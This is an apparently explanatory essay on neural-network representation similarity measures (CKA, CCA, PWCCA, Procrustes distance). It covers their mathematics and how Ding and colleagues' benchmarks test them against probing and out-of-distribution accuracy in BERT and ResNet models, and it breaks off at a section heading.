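# Testing representation similarity measures against downstream performance, and the limits of benchmarks for interpretability tools

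## What do representation similarity measures compute, and why do they disagree?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers made up of artificial neurons. For every input, each neuron produces one number, called its activation. These numbers result from training rather than a programmer's choices, and two runs of the same training recipe produce different ones. Researchers study activations to learn more about a network than its final answers show. They often compare activations to find out whether two networks process images in the same way, or how much a second round of training has changed a network.

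Representation similarity measures reduce the comparison of two representations to a single number. Researchers have proposed dozens of them (*ReSi*, by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), compares 24), and the popular ones often contradict one another. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), proposed judging each measure by whether its distances track differences in what the networks can do. Anyone who uses an interpretability tool, meaning any method for showing what goes on inside a network, faces the same difficulty, because usually nobody knows the right answer to check the tool's output against.

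### A layer as a matrix

A layer's representation of a fixed list of $n$ inputs is a matrix $A$ with $p$ rows and $n$ columns, where $p$ is the number of neurons in the layer. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $j$. A second layer, from the same network or another one, gives a matrix $B$ with the same inputs in the same order, but possibly a different number of neurons. A similarity measure is a function that takes $A$ and $B$ and returns one number. Some measures return a similarity that equals 1 for a perfect match, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance.

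*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out that the neurons of different networks have no natural correspondence. Neuron 17 in one network may play the same role as neuron 402 in another, or that role may be spread across fifty neurons. Subtracting $B$ from $A$ entry by entry would therefore be pointless. Every measure has to treat some differences between $A$ and $B$ as irrelevant, and the measures differ mainly in which differences they ignore.

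Before comparing representations, researchers usually centre each neuron by subtracting its average activation over the $n$ inputs. Many then remove overall scale by dividing the matrix by its Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

Researchers have used these measures in varied ways. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared image classifiers that had learned real labels with classifiers that had memorised random ones. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used a measure to diagnose a network that was too deep. When they repeated its layers eight times, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and simple classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy had stopped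 rising before the halfway point. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* and *RL's Razor* (2025) applied the same measure to forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns new ones.

### Three measures

The measure in all three of those last studies is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. It compares inputs with inputs instead of neurons with neurons. For every pair of inputs, take the dot product of their two columns in $A$, which is large when the layer responds to both strongly and in the same way. This gives an $n \times n$ table, $A^\top A$. The table for $B$ has the same size, however many neurons $B$ has, and its entries line up with those of the first. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it. As a distance, in its common linear form:

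$$d_{\text{CKA}}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\|AB^\top\|_F^2}{\|AA^\top\|_F\,\|BB^\top\|_F}$$

The numerator, $\|AB^\top\|_F^2$, equals $\mathrm{tr}(A^\top A\,B^\top B)$, which is the dot product of the two tables. Rotating $A$ replaces it with $RA$, where $R^\top R = I$, and this leaves $A^\top A$ unchanged. If $A$ is multiplied by a constant, the constant cancels in the ratio. CKA is therefore unaffected by rotations (including reflections and reorderings of the neurons) and uniform scaling, but it changes when one direction is stretched more than another.

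The same survey counts CKA among the most widely used measures, but researchers are still revising it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the standard estimator can inflate similarity when there are few inputs, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes replacing the cosine with a distance between the two tables.

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, is an older statistical method that looks for matching directions. A direction in $A$ is a weighted sum of its neurons, $w^\top A$, which yields one number per input. CCA picks a set of weights for each layer so that the two resulting lists correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it runs out of neurons in the smaller layer:

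$$\rho_i = \mathrm{corr}\big(w_i^\top A,\; v_i^\top B\big), \qquad d_{\text{CCA}}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\rho_1 + \dots + \rho_p}{p}$$

where $w_i$ and $v_i$ are the weights that CCA picks for the $i$-th pair, and $p$ is the number of pairs.

CCA's weights can take any values, so they can undo any invertible linear map of the activations. For example, if one direction of $A$ is multiplied by a thousand, the weights along that direction shrink to compensate. These maps therefore don't change CCA scores. They include all the maps that leave CKA scores unchanged, and many others.

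The plain average also counts every matched pair equally. Morcos and colleagues found that many of the correlations went on changing long after a network's performance had levelled off, and took these for noise. Their projection-weighted version, PWCCA, gives each correlation a weight according to how much of the original activations it accounts for:

$$d_{\text{PWCCA}}(A,B) = \frac{\alpha_1(1-\rho_1) + \dots + \alpha_p(1-\rho_p)}{\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_p}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |h_i \cdot a_j|$$

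Here $a_j$ is the $j$-th row of $A$, and $h_i$ is the $i$-th matched direction $w_i^\top A$, scaled to length one. The weights depend only on $A$, so swapping $A$ and $B$ can change the result. PWCCA also lacks the strict invariance of CCA, because rotating $A$ changes the sums of absolute values and therefore the score, as Kornblith and colleagues note in their comparison of the measures. PWCCA still gives distance 0 whenever every $\rho_i$ equals 1.

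Orthogonal Procrustes distance treats each representation as a cloud of points, one per input. It rotates and reflects one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other, and adds up what is left:

$$d_{\text{Proc}}(A,B) = \min_{R^\top R = I} \|B - RA\|_F^2$$

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) gives the same picture for the unsquared distance. The minimum has a closed form. Expanding the square gives

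$$\|B - RA\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(RAB^\top),$$

so the best rotation is the one that makes the trace largest. Write the singular value decomposition of the product as $AB^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$. Then $\mathrm{tr}(RAB^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(Z\Sigma)$ with $Z = V^\top R U$. This $Z$ is itself orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries exceeds 1, and the trace can be no larger than the sum of the singular values. The choice $R = VU^\top$ reaches that bound. The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm, $\|\cdot\|_*$, and so

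$$d_{\text{Proc}}(A,B) = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\,\|AB^\top\|_*$$

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) credits this solution to Schönemann and proves it for matrices with inputs as rows, where the transpose is on the other factor. Ding and colleagues put neurons in the rows but write $A^\top B$, which would correspond to rotating the inputs into one another. Procrustes distance is invariant only to rotations and reflections. It also depends on scale unless each matrix is first divided by its norm, in which case the distance lies between 0 and 2.

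### One pair of layers, three answers

A small example shows how far apart the answers can be. Leave out centring, and take three neurons and three inputs:

$$A = \mathrm{diag}(10, 3, 1), \qquad B = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1, 3)$$

Both layers have the same dominant direction, with strength 10, and the same two weaker directions, with strengths 3 and 1. They differ in which weaker direction has strength 3. Both have squared norm $100 + 9 + 1 = 110$.

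Each row of $B$ is a multiple of the corresponding row of $A$, so every CCA correlation is 1 and the CCA distance is 0. The PWCCA distance is also 0. The matrix $AB^\top = \mathrm{diag}(100, 3, 3)$ has squared norm 10,018, while $AA^\top$ and $BB^\top$ each have squared norm 10,082, so the CKA distance is $1 - 10{,}018/10{,}082$, about 0.006. The nuclear norm of $AB^\top$ is 106, so the raw Procrustes distance is $110 + 110 - 212 = 8$, and the normalised distance is $8/110$, about 0.073.

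The example is unfair to CCA in one respect, because it has only three inputs and three neurons. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same score to all full-rank representations when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With three of each, CCA therefore gives a distance of zero between any two invertible matrices. But all the distances in the example stay the same if the strengths 10, 3 and 1 are applied to three mutually orthogonal patterns of activity over a thousand inputs. CCA's zero therefore comes from ignoring invertible linear maps, however many inputs there are.

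With that many inputs, a second case is possible, in which $B$ has the same dominant pattern as before, but its two weaker patterns are new and unrelated to those in $A$.

| Measure | Same patterns, two strengths swapped | Two weaker patterns replaced |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean correlation) | 0 | 0.667 |
| PWCCA | 0 | about 0.3 |
| CKA | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Procrustes, normalised | 0.073 | 0.182 |

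CCA now gives the largest distance of all, and CKA has hardly moved. A formula from Kornblith and colleagues explains both. Let $u_A^i$ be the $i$-th pattern in $A$ and $\lambda_A^i$ the square of its strength, and likewise for $B$. Then the CKA similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_A^i \lambda_B^j \langle u_A^i, u_B^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_A^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_B^j)^2}}$$

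and the version of CCA that averages squared correlations is the same double sum with every $\lambda$ set to 1, divided by the number of neurons. In CKA the strengths effectively enter to the fourth power. The dominant pattern supplies 10,000 of the 10,082 in the denominator, more than 99%, so nothing that happens to the two weaker patterns can push the distance above 0.0082. In Procrustes distance the strengths enter squared, and the dominant pattern's share is 100 out of 110, or 91%. In CCA it is one third, the same as for each of the others, and a pattern that is pure noise would get a third too.

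Much of the disagreement, then, is about how much weight the weak directions deserve. If they carry information that the network uses, CKA will miss real differences. CCA will report large differences between networks that are alike in every way that matters if the weak directions are mostly leftovers from training. Ding and colleagues suggest both problems as possible explanations for what they later saw in real networks.

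### What should a measure ignore?

Some researchers have argued that a similarity measure should ignore any invertible linear map applied to a representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), traces this argument to Raghu and co-workers. The next layer computes a function of $WA + b$, where $A$ is the representation, $W$ the weights and $b$ the offsets. Replacing $A$ with $MA$ and $W$ with $WM^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $M$, leaves the output unchanged. Since the network behaves identically, the two representations are arguably the same.

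Kornblith and colleagues reply that invertible linear maps do affect training. In the linear case, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns fastest along the strongest directions of its input, so stretching the activations changes what the next layer would learn. They also observe that networks trained from different starting points develop similar strong directions, which suggests that the strength of a direction carries information. A measure that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of individual neurons must ignore every invertible linear map, because any such map breaks down into a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation.

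Both sides seem right about the facts they cite. One argument concerns what the next layer could compute if its weights adapted perfectly, and the other concerns what training tends to produce. Neither establishes whether a given difference affects the tasks the network is meant to do. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure depends on context, and give a case where even CKA and Procrustes ignore too much. In some word embeddings, each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". Rotating the embedding destroys that meaning, but both measures ignore rotations.

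### Bringing in what networks can do

One can look at performance instead of arguing about invariances. Ding and colleagues use "functionality" to mean a number that measures how well a representation, or the model it belongs to, does at some task. They use two kinds of functionality.

Probing accuracy is measured on a single layer. Researchers freeze the network, run labelled examples through it, and train a simple classifier, usually linear, on that layer's activations alone. If the classifier can tell positive film reviews from negative ones in reviews it wasn't trained on, the layer holds information about sentiment in a form that is easy to extract.

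Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the whole model's accuracy on data unlike its training data. For example, a classifier trained on clean photographs might be tested on the same kind of photograph with added noise or altered contrast. Models with almost equal accuracy on familiar data can differ widely in OOD accuracy.

Testing whether a measure tracks functionality requires comparing a list of distances with a list of performance gaps. The raw values are unsuitable because they are not on a common scale, as with 0.006 from CKA and 0.073 from Procrustes, so rank correlation compares only their order. Spearman's $\rho$ (unrelated to the $\rho_i$ of CCA) replaces each value with its rank in its list and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of item pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Both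 range from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

Suppose a measure ranks four networks 1, 2, 3, 4 by their distance from a fifth, and their gaps in accuracy from the fifth rank 1, 2, 4, 3. The two rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so $\tau$ is $(5 - 1)/6$, or 0.67, and Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.8. Because both statistics use only ranks, squaring the Procrustes distance, as Ding and colleagues do, doesn't change them.

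### Do two random seeds give the same representation?

The disagreement matters most when researchers ask whether two networks with the same architecture, data and training method learn similar representations if they differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and usually the order of the training examples. If they do, a finding about the inside of one network should carry over to the other; otherwise, the finding may be true of only one training run.

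Kornblith and colleagues assumed that the answer is yes and based a check on that assumption. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional image classifier from different initial weights. For each layer in one copy, they found the layer in another copy that a measure rated most similar, and counted how often it was at the same depth. Linear CKA matched the layers correctly 99.3% of the time and PWCCA 11.1%, about what guessing would achieve. But when they repeated the check in an appendix on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, every measure passed. PWCCA scored between 87.0% and 96.1% and linear CKA between 73.6% and 95.6%, depending on where in each sublayer they took the activations. The check also tests only which layer a measure rates most similar, so it provides little information about how similar that layer is.

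Morcos and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the solutions were quite diverse. Using PWCCA, they found that wider networks were more similar across seeds, but that distances in the later layers stayed well above zero even among networks that generalised. Ding and colleagues found a similar disagreement between PWCCA and CKA in BERT, an early Transformer language model. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes networks from different seeds as similar, with aligned subspaces despite different coordinates.

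Both readings can be true of the same networks. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) restricts image classifiers to two-dimensional representations so that they can be inspected visually. Across ten seeds, automobiles were always next to trucks and cats next to dogs, but airplanes were next to birds in only five. The authors guess that some classes resemble each other so much that separating them would hurt performance, while others can go in several places equally well.

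Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, give reason to think some differences between seeds do matter, so a similarity measure should not ignore them all. They trained 278 small Transformers, differing only in seed, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, and the final training losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines joining cities, using only examples whose cities were all in the Americas or all outside them. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Training two of the low-accuracy networks to reproduce the internal activations of a high-accuracy one raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, but training them to reproduce its outputs left them at the bottom of the range.

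This setting is small and artificial, and how often real language models behave the same way is an open question. To be useful here, a measure has to separate the 15 networks that generalised well from the other 263. A measure that places all 278 close together misses a sevenfold difference in what they can do, and so does one that spreads them out without separating those two groups.

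## How can a similarity measure be tested against what networks do?

Ding and colleagues judge a similarity measure by its sensitivity and specificity, much as doctors judge a diagnostic test. A sensitive test comes out positive for people who have the disease, and a specific test comes out negative for people who don't. Likewise, a sensitive similarity measure gives a larger distance when a change affects what a network can do, and a specific one keeps the distance small when a change has no such effect.

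Applying these ideas requires a ground truth about which changes matter, established without using the measure. The paper first relied on two intuitions, then replaced them with measurements of functionality, which contradicted part of what the intuitions had suggested.

### Two intuitive tests

One intuition is that networks differing only in random seed have nearly the same representations, since their predictions on familiar data are highly correlated. To check the measures against this intuition, researchers pretrained two copies of BERT base, a version of BERT with 12 layers of 768 neurons, from different seeds. They ran both on sentences from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs used to test whether a model can tell if the second sentence follows from the first. They then computed the distance from every layer of the first network to every layer of both networks, and averaged the results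 over five such pairs of networks.

When two networks are trained from different seeds, the PWCCA distance from layer 7 of one to layer 7 of the other is larger than its distance to any other layer of its own network, even the first and the last. By this measure, changing the seed produces a larger distance than a large change in depth. CKA gives nearly the opposite result, with the two layer 7s closer to each other than layer 7 is to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance falls in between, because two layers of one network have to be four or five apart before their distance exceeds the distance between seeds.

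The other intuition is that a representation loses something important when enough of its principal components are removed. Principal components are the directions in which a layer's activations vary, sorted from strongest to weakest, like the patterns with strengths 10, 3 and 1 in the earlier example. The experiment tracked probing accuracy on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, as components were removed, starting with the weakest. For the last layer of BERT base, accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

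A raw distance of, say, 0.05 means nothing by itself, so each measure needed its own baseline, which was the average distance it gives between two networks trained from different seeds. A deletion counted as detectable once its distance exceeded that baseline.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Probing accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
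| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

When 97% of the 768 components have been removed, only about 23 remain, and the probe has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Yet the damage up to that point, measured by CKA, is smaller than the difference between two training runs.

The formulas for CKA and Procrustes distance make this less surprising. Let $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_p$ be the strengths of the components of $A$, and let $\hat{A}$ be what remains when only the $m$ strongest are kept. Then $A\hat{A}^\top$ has singular values $s_1^2, \dots, s_m^2$, and the two distances (with both matrices normalised for Procrustes) simplify to

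$$d_{\text{CKA}}(A,\hat{A}) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le m} s_i^4}{\sum_{i \le p} s_i^4}}, \qquad d_{\text{Proc}}(A,\hat{A}) = 2 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le m} s_i^2}{\sum_{i \le p} s_i^2}}$$

If a representation has three components with strengths 10, 3 and 1, deleting the two weaker ones gives a CKA distance of 0.004 and a Procrustes distance of 0.093 from the original. A probe that relies on the weaker components can therefore lose much of its accuracy while the CKA distance barely changes.

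So PWCCA fails the seed test and CKA fails the deletion test. But both conclusions depend on the intuition that differences between seeds don't matter, because the deletion test counts a change as detectable only if it is larger than the distance between seeds. If some of those differences do matter, a large PWCCA distance between two seeds may be partly correct, and the deletion test's threshold is doubtful.

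### Replacing intuition with a score

Ding and colleagues had an independent way to justify the seed test. They trained probes on every layer of their BERT models and found that probing accuracy changes a great deal with depth and only slightly with seed. That is a reason to want a measure that responds more to depth than to seed. It also suggests skipping the intuition and comparing distances with accuracies directly. Their general procedure needs a distance $d$ and a functionality $f$:

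1. Collect a set $S$ of representations that differ in some respect, such as layer depth or random seed.
2. Choose a reference representation $A$ from the set. When $f$ is an accuracy, the authors take the representation with the highest one.
3. For every representation $B$ in the set, compute the gap in functionality $|f(A) - f(B)|$ and the distance $d(A, B)$.
4. Report the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances, as Spearman's $\rho$ or Kendall's $\tau$.

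The test uses the best-performing network as the reference because networks can do badly in many different ways. A weak network may be far from the good ones and even further from other weak ones that make different mistakes. If a weak network were the reference, another weak network could be far from it and still have the same accuracy. With the best network as the reference, networks are more likely to become less similar to it as their accuracy falls.

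The table below shows the procedure on five invented representations from two networks with different seeds. $A$ is the reference, and the last two columns give each representation's distance from $A$ under two invented measures.

| Representation | Seed | Layer | Probing accuracy | Gap from $A$ | Measure 1 | Measure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 | 12 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ | 2 | 12 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
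| $C$ | 1 | 9 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| $D$ | 2 | 9 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| $E$ | 1 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

With $A$ left out for now, the gaps put the other four in the order $B, C, D, E$. Measure 1 gives the same order, so both rank correlations are 1. Measure 2 gives the order $C, E, B, D$. Of the six pairs, it agrees with the gaps on three ($B$ and $D$, $C$ and $D$, $C$ and $E$) and disagrees on three, so $\tau$ is 0, and Spearman's $\rho$ is also 0. Measure 2 orders the layers correctly within each network, but it scores badly because it adds a large distance for a change of seed, and in this set the seed hardly affects accuracy. PWCCA showed the same pattern in the seed test.

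Step 3 covers every member of the set, so strictly $A$ is also compared with itself, which guarantees one agreement because the gap and the distance are both 0. With five representations, this raises Measure 2's Spearman correlation from 0 to 0.5. In general, a measure unrelated to functionality would score $3/(n+1)$ on average, where $n$ is the size of the set. With 100 representations this is only 0.03, but several of the scores below are not much higher.

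The procedure doesn't require assuming that seeds are irrelevant. If one seed gives a worse representation than another, a measure scores higher by placing the worse one further away. Its score drops if it separates seeds that are equally good.

### Four benchmarks

A set of representations together with a functionality makes a small benchmark. Ding and colleagues built four kinds, with 30,480 comparisons in all.

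The layer-depth benchmark formalises the seed test. Its language version uses 120 representations, one from each of the 12 layers of ten BERT base networks. The functionality is probing accuracy on SST-2 or on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The image version uses all 14 layers of five ResNet-14 networks, which are small convolutional classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Its probes learn to classify images from two other datasets, CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers.

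The deletion benchmark again uses the ten BERT networks. For each network, it includes 14 versions of a layer, made by deleting between 0 and 767 of the layer's 768 components, which gives 140 representations per layer. It covers only the last five layers, because probes on earlier layers did little better than guessing.

The fine-tuning benchmark and the challenge sets use OOD accuracy instead. The fine-tuning benchmark uses 100 BERT base networks released by McCoy, Min and Linzen. They all start from the same pretrained network and differ only in the seed used for fine-tuning on MNLI. The language challenge set has 100 networks of the smaller BERT medium size, which combine ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. The image challenge set has 100 ResNet-14s trained from different seeds.

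OOD accuracy is measured for a whole network, but a distance compares single layers, so these benchmarks were run once per layer and the correlations were averaged. The table gives the Spearman values.

| Benchmark | Functionality | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth, BERT | Probe: QNLI | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer depth, BERT | Probe: SST-2 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
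| Component deletion, BERT | Probe: SST-2 | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | OOD: HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Challenge set, BERT | OOD: Antonymy | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Challenge set, BERT | OOD: Numerical | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Layer depth, ResNet | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Layer depth, ResNet | Probe: SVHN | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Challenge set, ResNet | OOD: CIFAR-10C | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

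PWCCA has no scores for images because the ResNet layers have more neurons than there were input images, which makes CCA uninformative. The CKA value for CIFAR-10C comes from the paper's appendix. The summary table in the main text has 0.041 instead, which the appendix lists as a Kendall value for Procrustes.

The first three rows agree with the intuitive tests. PWCCA does worst when depth matters and seed mostly doesn't, and CKA does worst when the weaker components are deleted. The deletion result holds in every layer tested, and the gap is widest in the last layer, where PWCCA scores 0.955, Procrustes 0.932 and CKA 0.766.

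The smaller differences between measures are less reliable. The 120 representations in the depth benchmark come from only ten networks, so they aren't independent, and neither that benchmark nor the deletion benchmark included significance tests on these differences. CKA's lead of 0.014 over Procrustes on QNLI is therefore weak evidence that CKA is the better measure, even for that task.

### What the HANS result changed

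The networks in the fine-tuning benchmark score about equally well on ordinary MNLI sentences. HANS is a dataset built to expose a shortcut that such networks tend to learn, which is to answer "yes, it follows" whenever two sentences share most of their words. For example, "The judge helped the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The judge was helped by the lawyer", even though the two sentences have almost the same words. On the subset of HANS with pairs like this, where "yes" is always wrong, the 100 networks' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

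These networks differ only in their fine-tuning seed, yet all three measures correlate with the accuracy gaps on HANS. PWCCA, which failed the seed test, has the highest average correlation. Ding and colleagues conclude that some of the sensitivity to seed tracks real differences in functionality. Under the first intuition, all of that sensitivity would be noise, and a measure with perfect specificity would put the networks close together.

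This refines the seed test but doesn't invalidate it. The seed test compared pretraining seeds, while the HANS test compares fine-tuning seeds. The depth benchmark still shows that, for probing accuracy, PWCCA is too sensitive to the seed relative to depth. But the rule that a measure should always ignore the seed is wrong. A better rule would be that the distance between networks trained from different seeds should reflect how much their functionality differs, which depends on the task.

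The distances came from ordinary MNLI sentences, so a network's representations of those sentences held some information about how it would behave on HANS. Forecasting that behavior from the distances still requires HANS results, because picking the reference network requires knowing which one does best on HANS.

The average scores also hide a pattern across layers:

| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
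|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.361 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.543 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.647 |
| 9 | 0.589 | 0.419 | 0.641 |
| 12 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.574 |

The three measures are practically tied in the middle of the network, with CKA slightly ahead at layers 6 and 7. CKA then falls behind, and by the last layer it has lost most of its correlation. One possible reason is that fine-tuning concentrates the late layers on a few strong directions that separate the possible answers. If those directions are alike in all 100 networks, the differences that matter for HANS would be in weaker directions, which barely affect CKA. No published work has checked this for these networks.

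The fine-tuning runs are independent of each other, so Ding and colleagues could test the differences between measures here. They drew 100 networks at random with replacement, recomputed the correlations, and repeated this 2,000 times to get 95% confidence intervals. Their main text reports significant differences between all pairs of measures at most layers, with PWCCA best, then Procrustes, then CKA. The intervals in their appendix support a narrower claim for Spearman's $\rho$. At layers 1 to 7, every interval includes zero. From layer 8 onwards, CKA is clearly behind the other two, but PWCCA is clearly ahead of Procrustes only at layers 9, 11 and 12.

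### The challenge sets

Results on the challenge sets are evidence that distances between representations don't generally reveal how networks will behave on unfamiliar data, though the HANS results might suggest they do. Ding and colleagues tested the 100 BERT medium networks on two "stress tests" for MNLI models. The Antonymy test checks whether a network recognises the contradiction when a word is replaced by its opposite, and the Numerical test requires reasoning about quantities. They tested the ResNets on CIFAR-10C, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and altered contrast.

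The ResNets show why such a test is worth having. Their accuracies on clean photographs barely differ, with a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, but with altered contrast they range from roughly 40% to 65%. A measure that could distinguish the robust networks from the fragile ones by their activations on clean images would be useful.

None of the measures succeeded. Averaged over layers and corruptions, Procrustes scores 0.060 and CKA 0.057. A reference network's match with itself would produce 0.03. For individual corruptions, Procrustes scores range from 0.171 for shot noise, a kind of random speckling, to −0.225 for contrast. The negative score means that networks further from the most accurate one by the Procrustes measure tended to be closer to it in accuracy.

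On the Numerical test, the averages run from 0.031 for PWCCA to 0.122 for CKA, and most of the layer-by-layer correlations are not significant at the usual 5% level. Even those p-values are too low, because they are calculated as if networks that share a pretraining seed were independent. The Antonymy scores are weak, between 0.20 and 0.24, but the correlations for Procrustes and CKA are nominally significant at most layers. The paper's introduction describes a challenge set on which no measure does statistically better than chance. Among the language tests, only the Numerical test fits that description.

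Ding and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Accuracies on these tests vary less than on HANS, so there may be less signal to detect. Measures may also have more difficulty handling variation from pretraining and fine-tuning at the same time. The second explanation can't apply to the ResNets, which had no separate fine-tuning stage. A third possibility is that the relevant differences don't appear in activations on familiar inputs, in which case no measure that uses only those activations could pass.

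Ding and colleagues published the failures as test cases for new measures. They released 44.3 GB of activations, distances and accuracies. With the code in their repository, *sim metric*, anyone can add a distance function and score it without training a network.

Some later measures do better. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a corrected form of CKA tracks OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10C better than plain CKA, especially when the corruption is severe. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) combines the input-by-input similarity tables of several layers into one before comparing networks. Its measure, AD-CKA, scores 0.41 on Antonymy and 0.20 on Numerical. The paper labels these scores as Kendall's $\tau$, but the baselines beside them match the Spearman values from 2021, so the labels are probably swapped.

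The Antonymy result looks like progress, since no single layer scored above 0.35 with any of the three original measures. The Numerical result is less convincing because plain CKA, which averages 0.122 over the eight layers, scores 0.26 on layer 6 alone. Comparing AD-CKA with the best layer, picked after seeing the scores, is unfair because one of eight layers may do well by luck. But the average over layers is an easy baseline for a method that uses several layers together.

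### Why Procrustes was steady

Procrustes distance ranks first or second in all six language rows of the table. It averages 0.580, against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA, but these gaps may be too small to name a winner. Its consistency is more interesting, particularly because researchers had largely overlooked the measure. Ding and colleagues note that Morcos, Raghu and Bengio don't mention it and that Kornblith and co-authors discuss it only in an appendix.

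Their explanation starts from the kind of case discussed earlier, in which two representations have the same patterns but different strengths. CCA is unaffected by such differences, CKA is sensitive mainly to those in the strongest patterns, and Procrustes distance here equals the sum of the squared differences in strength.

The authors connect this to their BERT results. They suggest that training from a new seed mainly changes the weak, unimportant components, while each layer of a single network passes these components on to the next. That would explain why CCA rates layers of the same network as similar and networks from different seeds as very different, and why CKA misses moderate changes that affect accuracy. Procrustes distance gives weak components more weight than CKA does but less than CCA does.

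This argument fits the scores rather well. A measure with an intermediate weighting should seldom be the best or the worst, and Procrustes is second in five of the six language rows. But the paper says only that the argument may help explain the results. Real networks differ in their patterns as well as in their strengths, and none of the paper's experiments varies only the weighting. The argument also doesn't guarantee that an intermediate weighting suits other networks. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the layer-depth test on image classifiers trained on SVHN. Procrustes scored 0.99 for a convolutional network but showed no significant correlation for a Transformer.

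### What the authors say the benchmarks leave out

Ding and colleagues did not expect correlations near 1, because a measure should respond to every important difference between two representations, while each benchmark scores it against only one functionality. For example, two layers may be equally good at recognising sentiment but encode very different information about grammar. A measure that correctly separates them would score lower on an SST-2 sentiment benchmark. Ding and colleagues therefore judge a measure by whether its correlation is consistently high across many functionalities.

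They had only a handful of test cases, which they name as the main limitation. Their networks vary in seed, depth and number of components. They suggest adding networks that differ in architecture, in the amount of training data, or in whether they were trained on real or shuffled labels. They also propose testing other functionalities, such as how quickly a network learns new tasks. They see the method as a "counter-audit", a check on the tools people use to audit models, and hope it will be applied to other kinds of interpretability tool.

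If functionality is the ground truth, one could also skip similarity measures and define the distance between two representations as their difference in performance. Feng and colleagues proposed this in 2020, using accuracy on a few probing tasks. Ding and colleagues object that a few probes may not capture all the differences between two representations. A distance computed from the activations can also point to a difference that nobody has thought to test. A performance-based distance would reveal a gap in OOD accuracy, for instance, only if the right test set were already available.

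## What does agreement with downstream performance prove about a measure?

A high score on one of these benchmarks counts in a measure's favour only if the reasoning behind the benchmark is sound. Ding and colleagues don't lay that reasoning out as premises, but it amounts to this:

1. Representations matter because of what they let a network do.
2. If two representations differ in functionality, they differ in a way that matters.
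3. A good measure gives larger distances to representations that differ more in ways that matter.

A good measure's distances should therefore tend to rise with the gaps in functionality. Premise 3 is close to a definition, but the other two have problems. Rank correlation also requires an unlisted assumption that two representations with equal functionality are alike in every way that matters. Without it, we would have no reason to penalize a measure for placing two equally accurate networks far apart.

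### Equal accuracy can hide different behaviour

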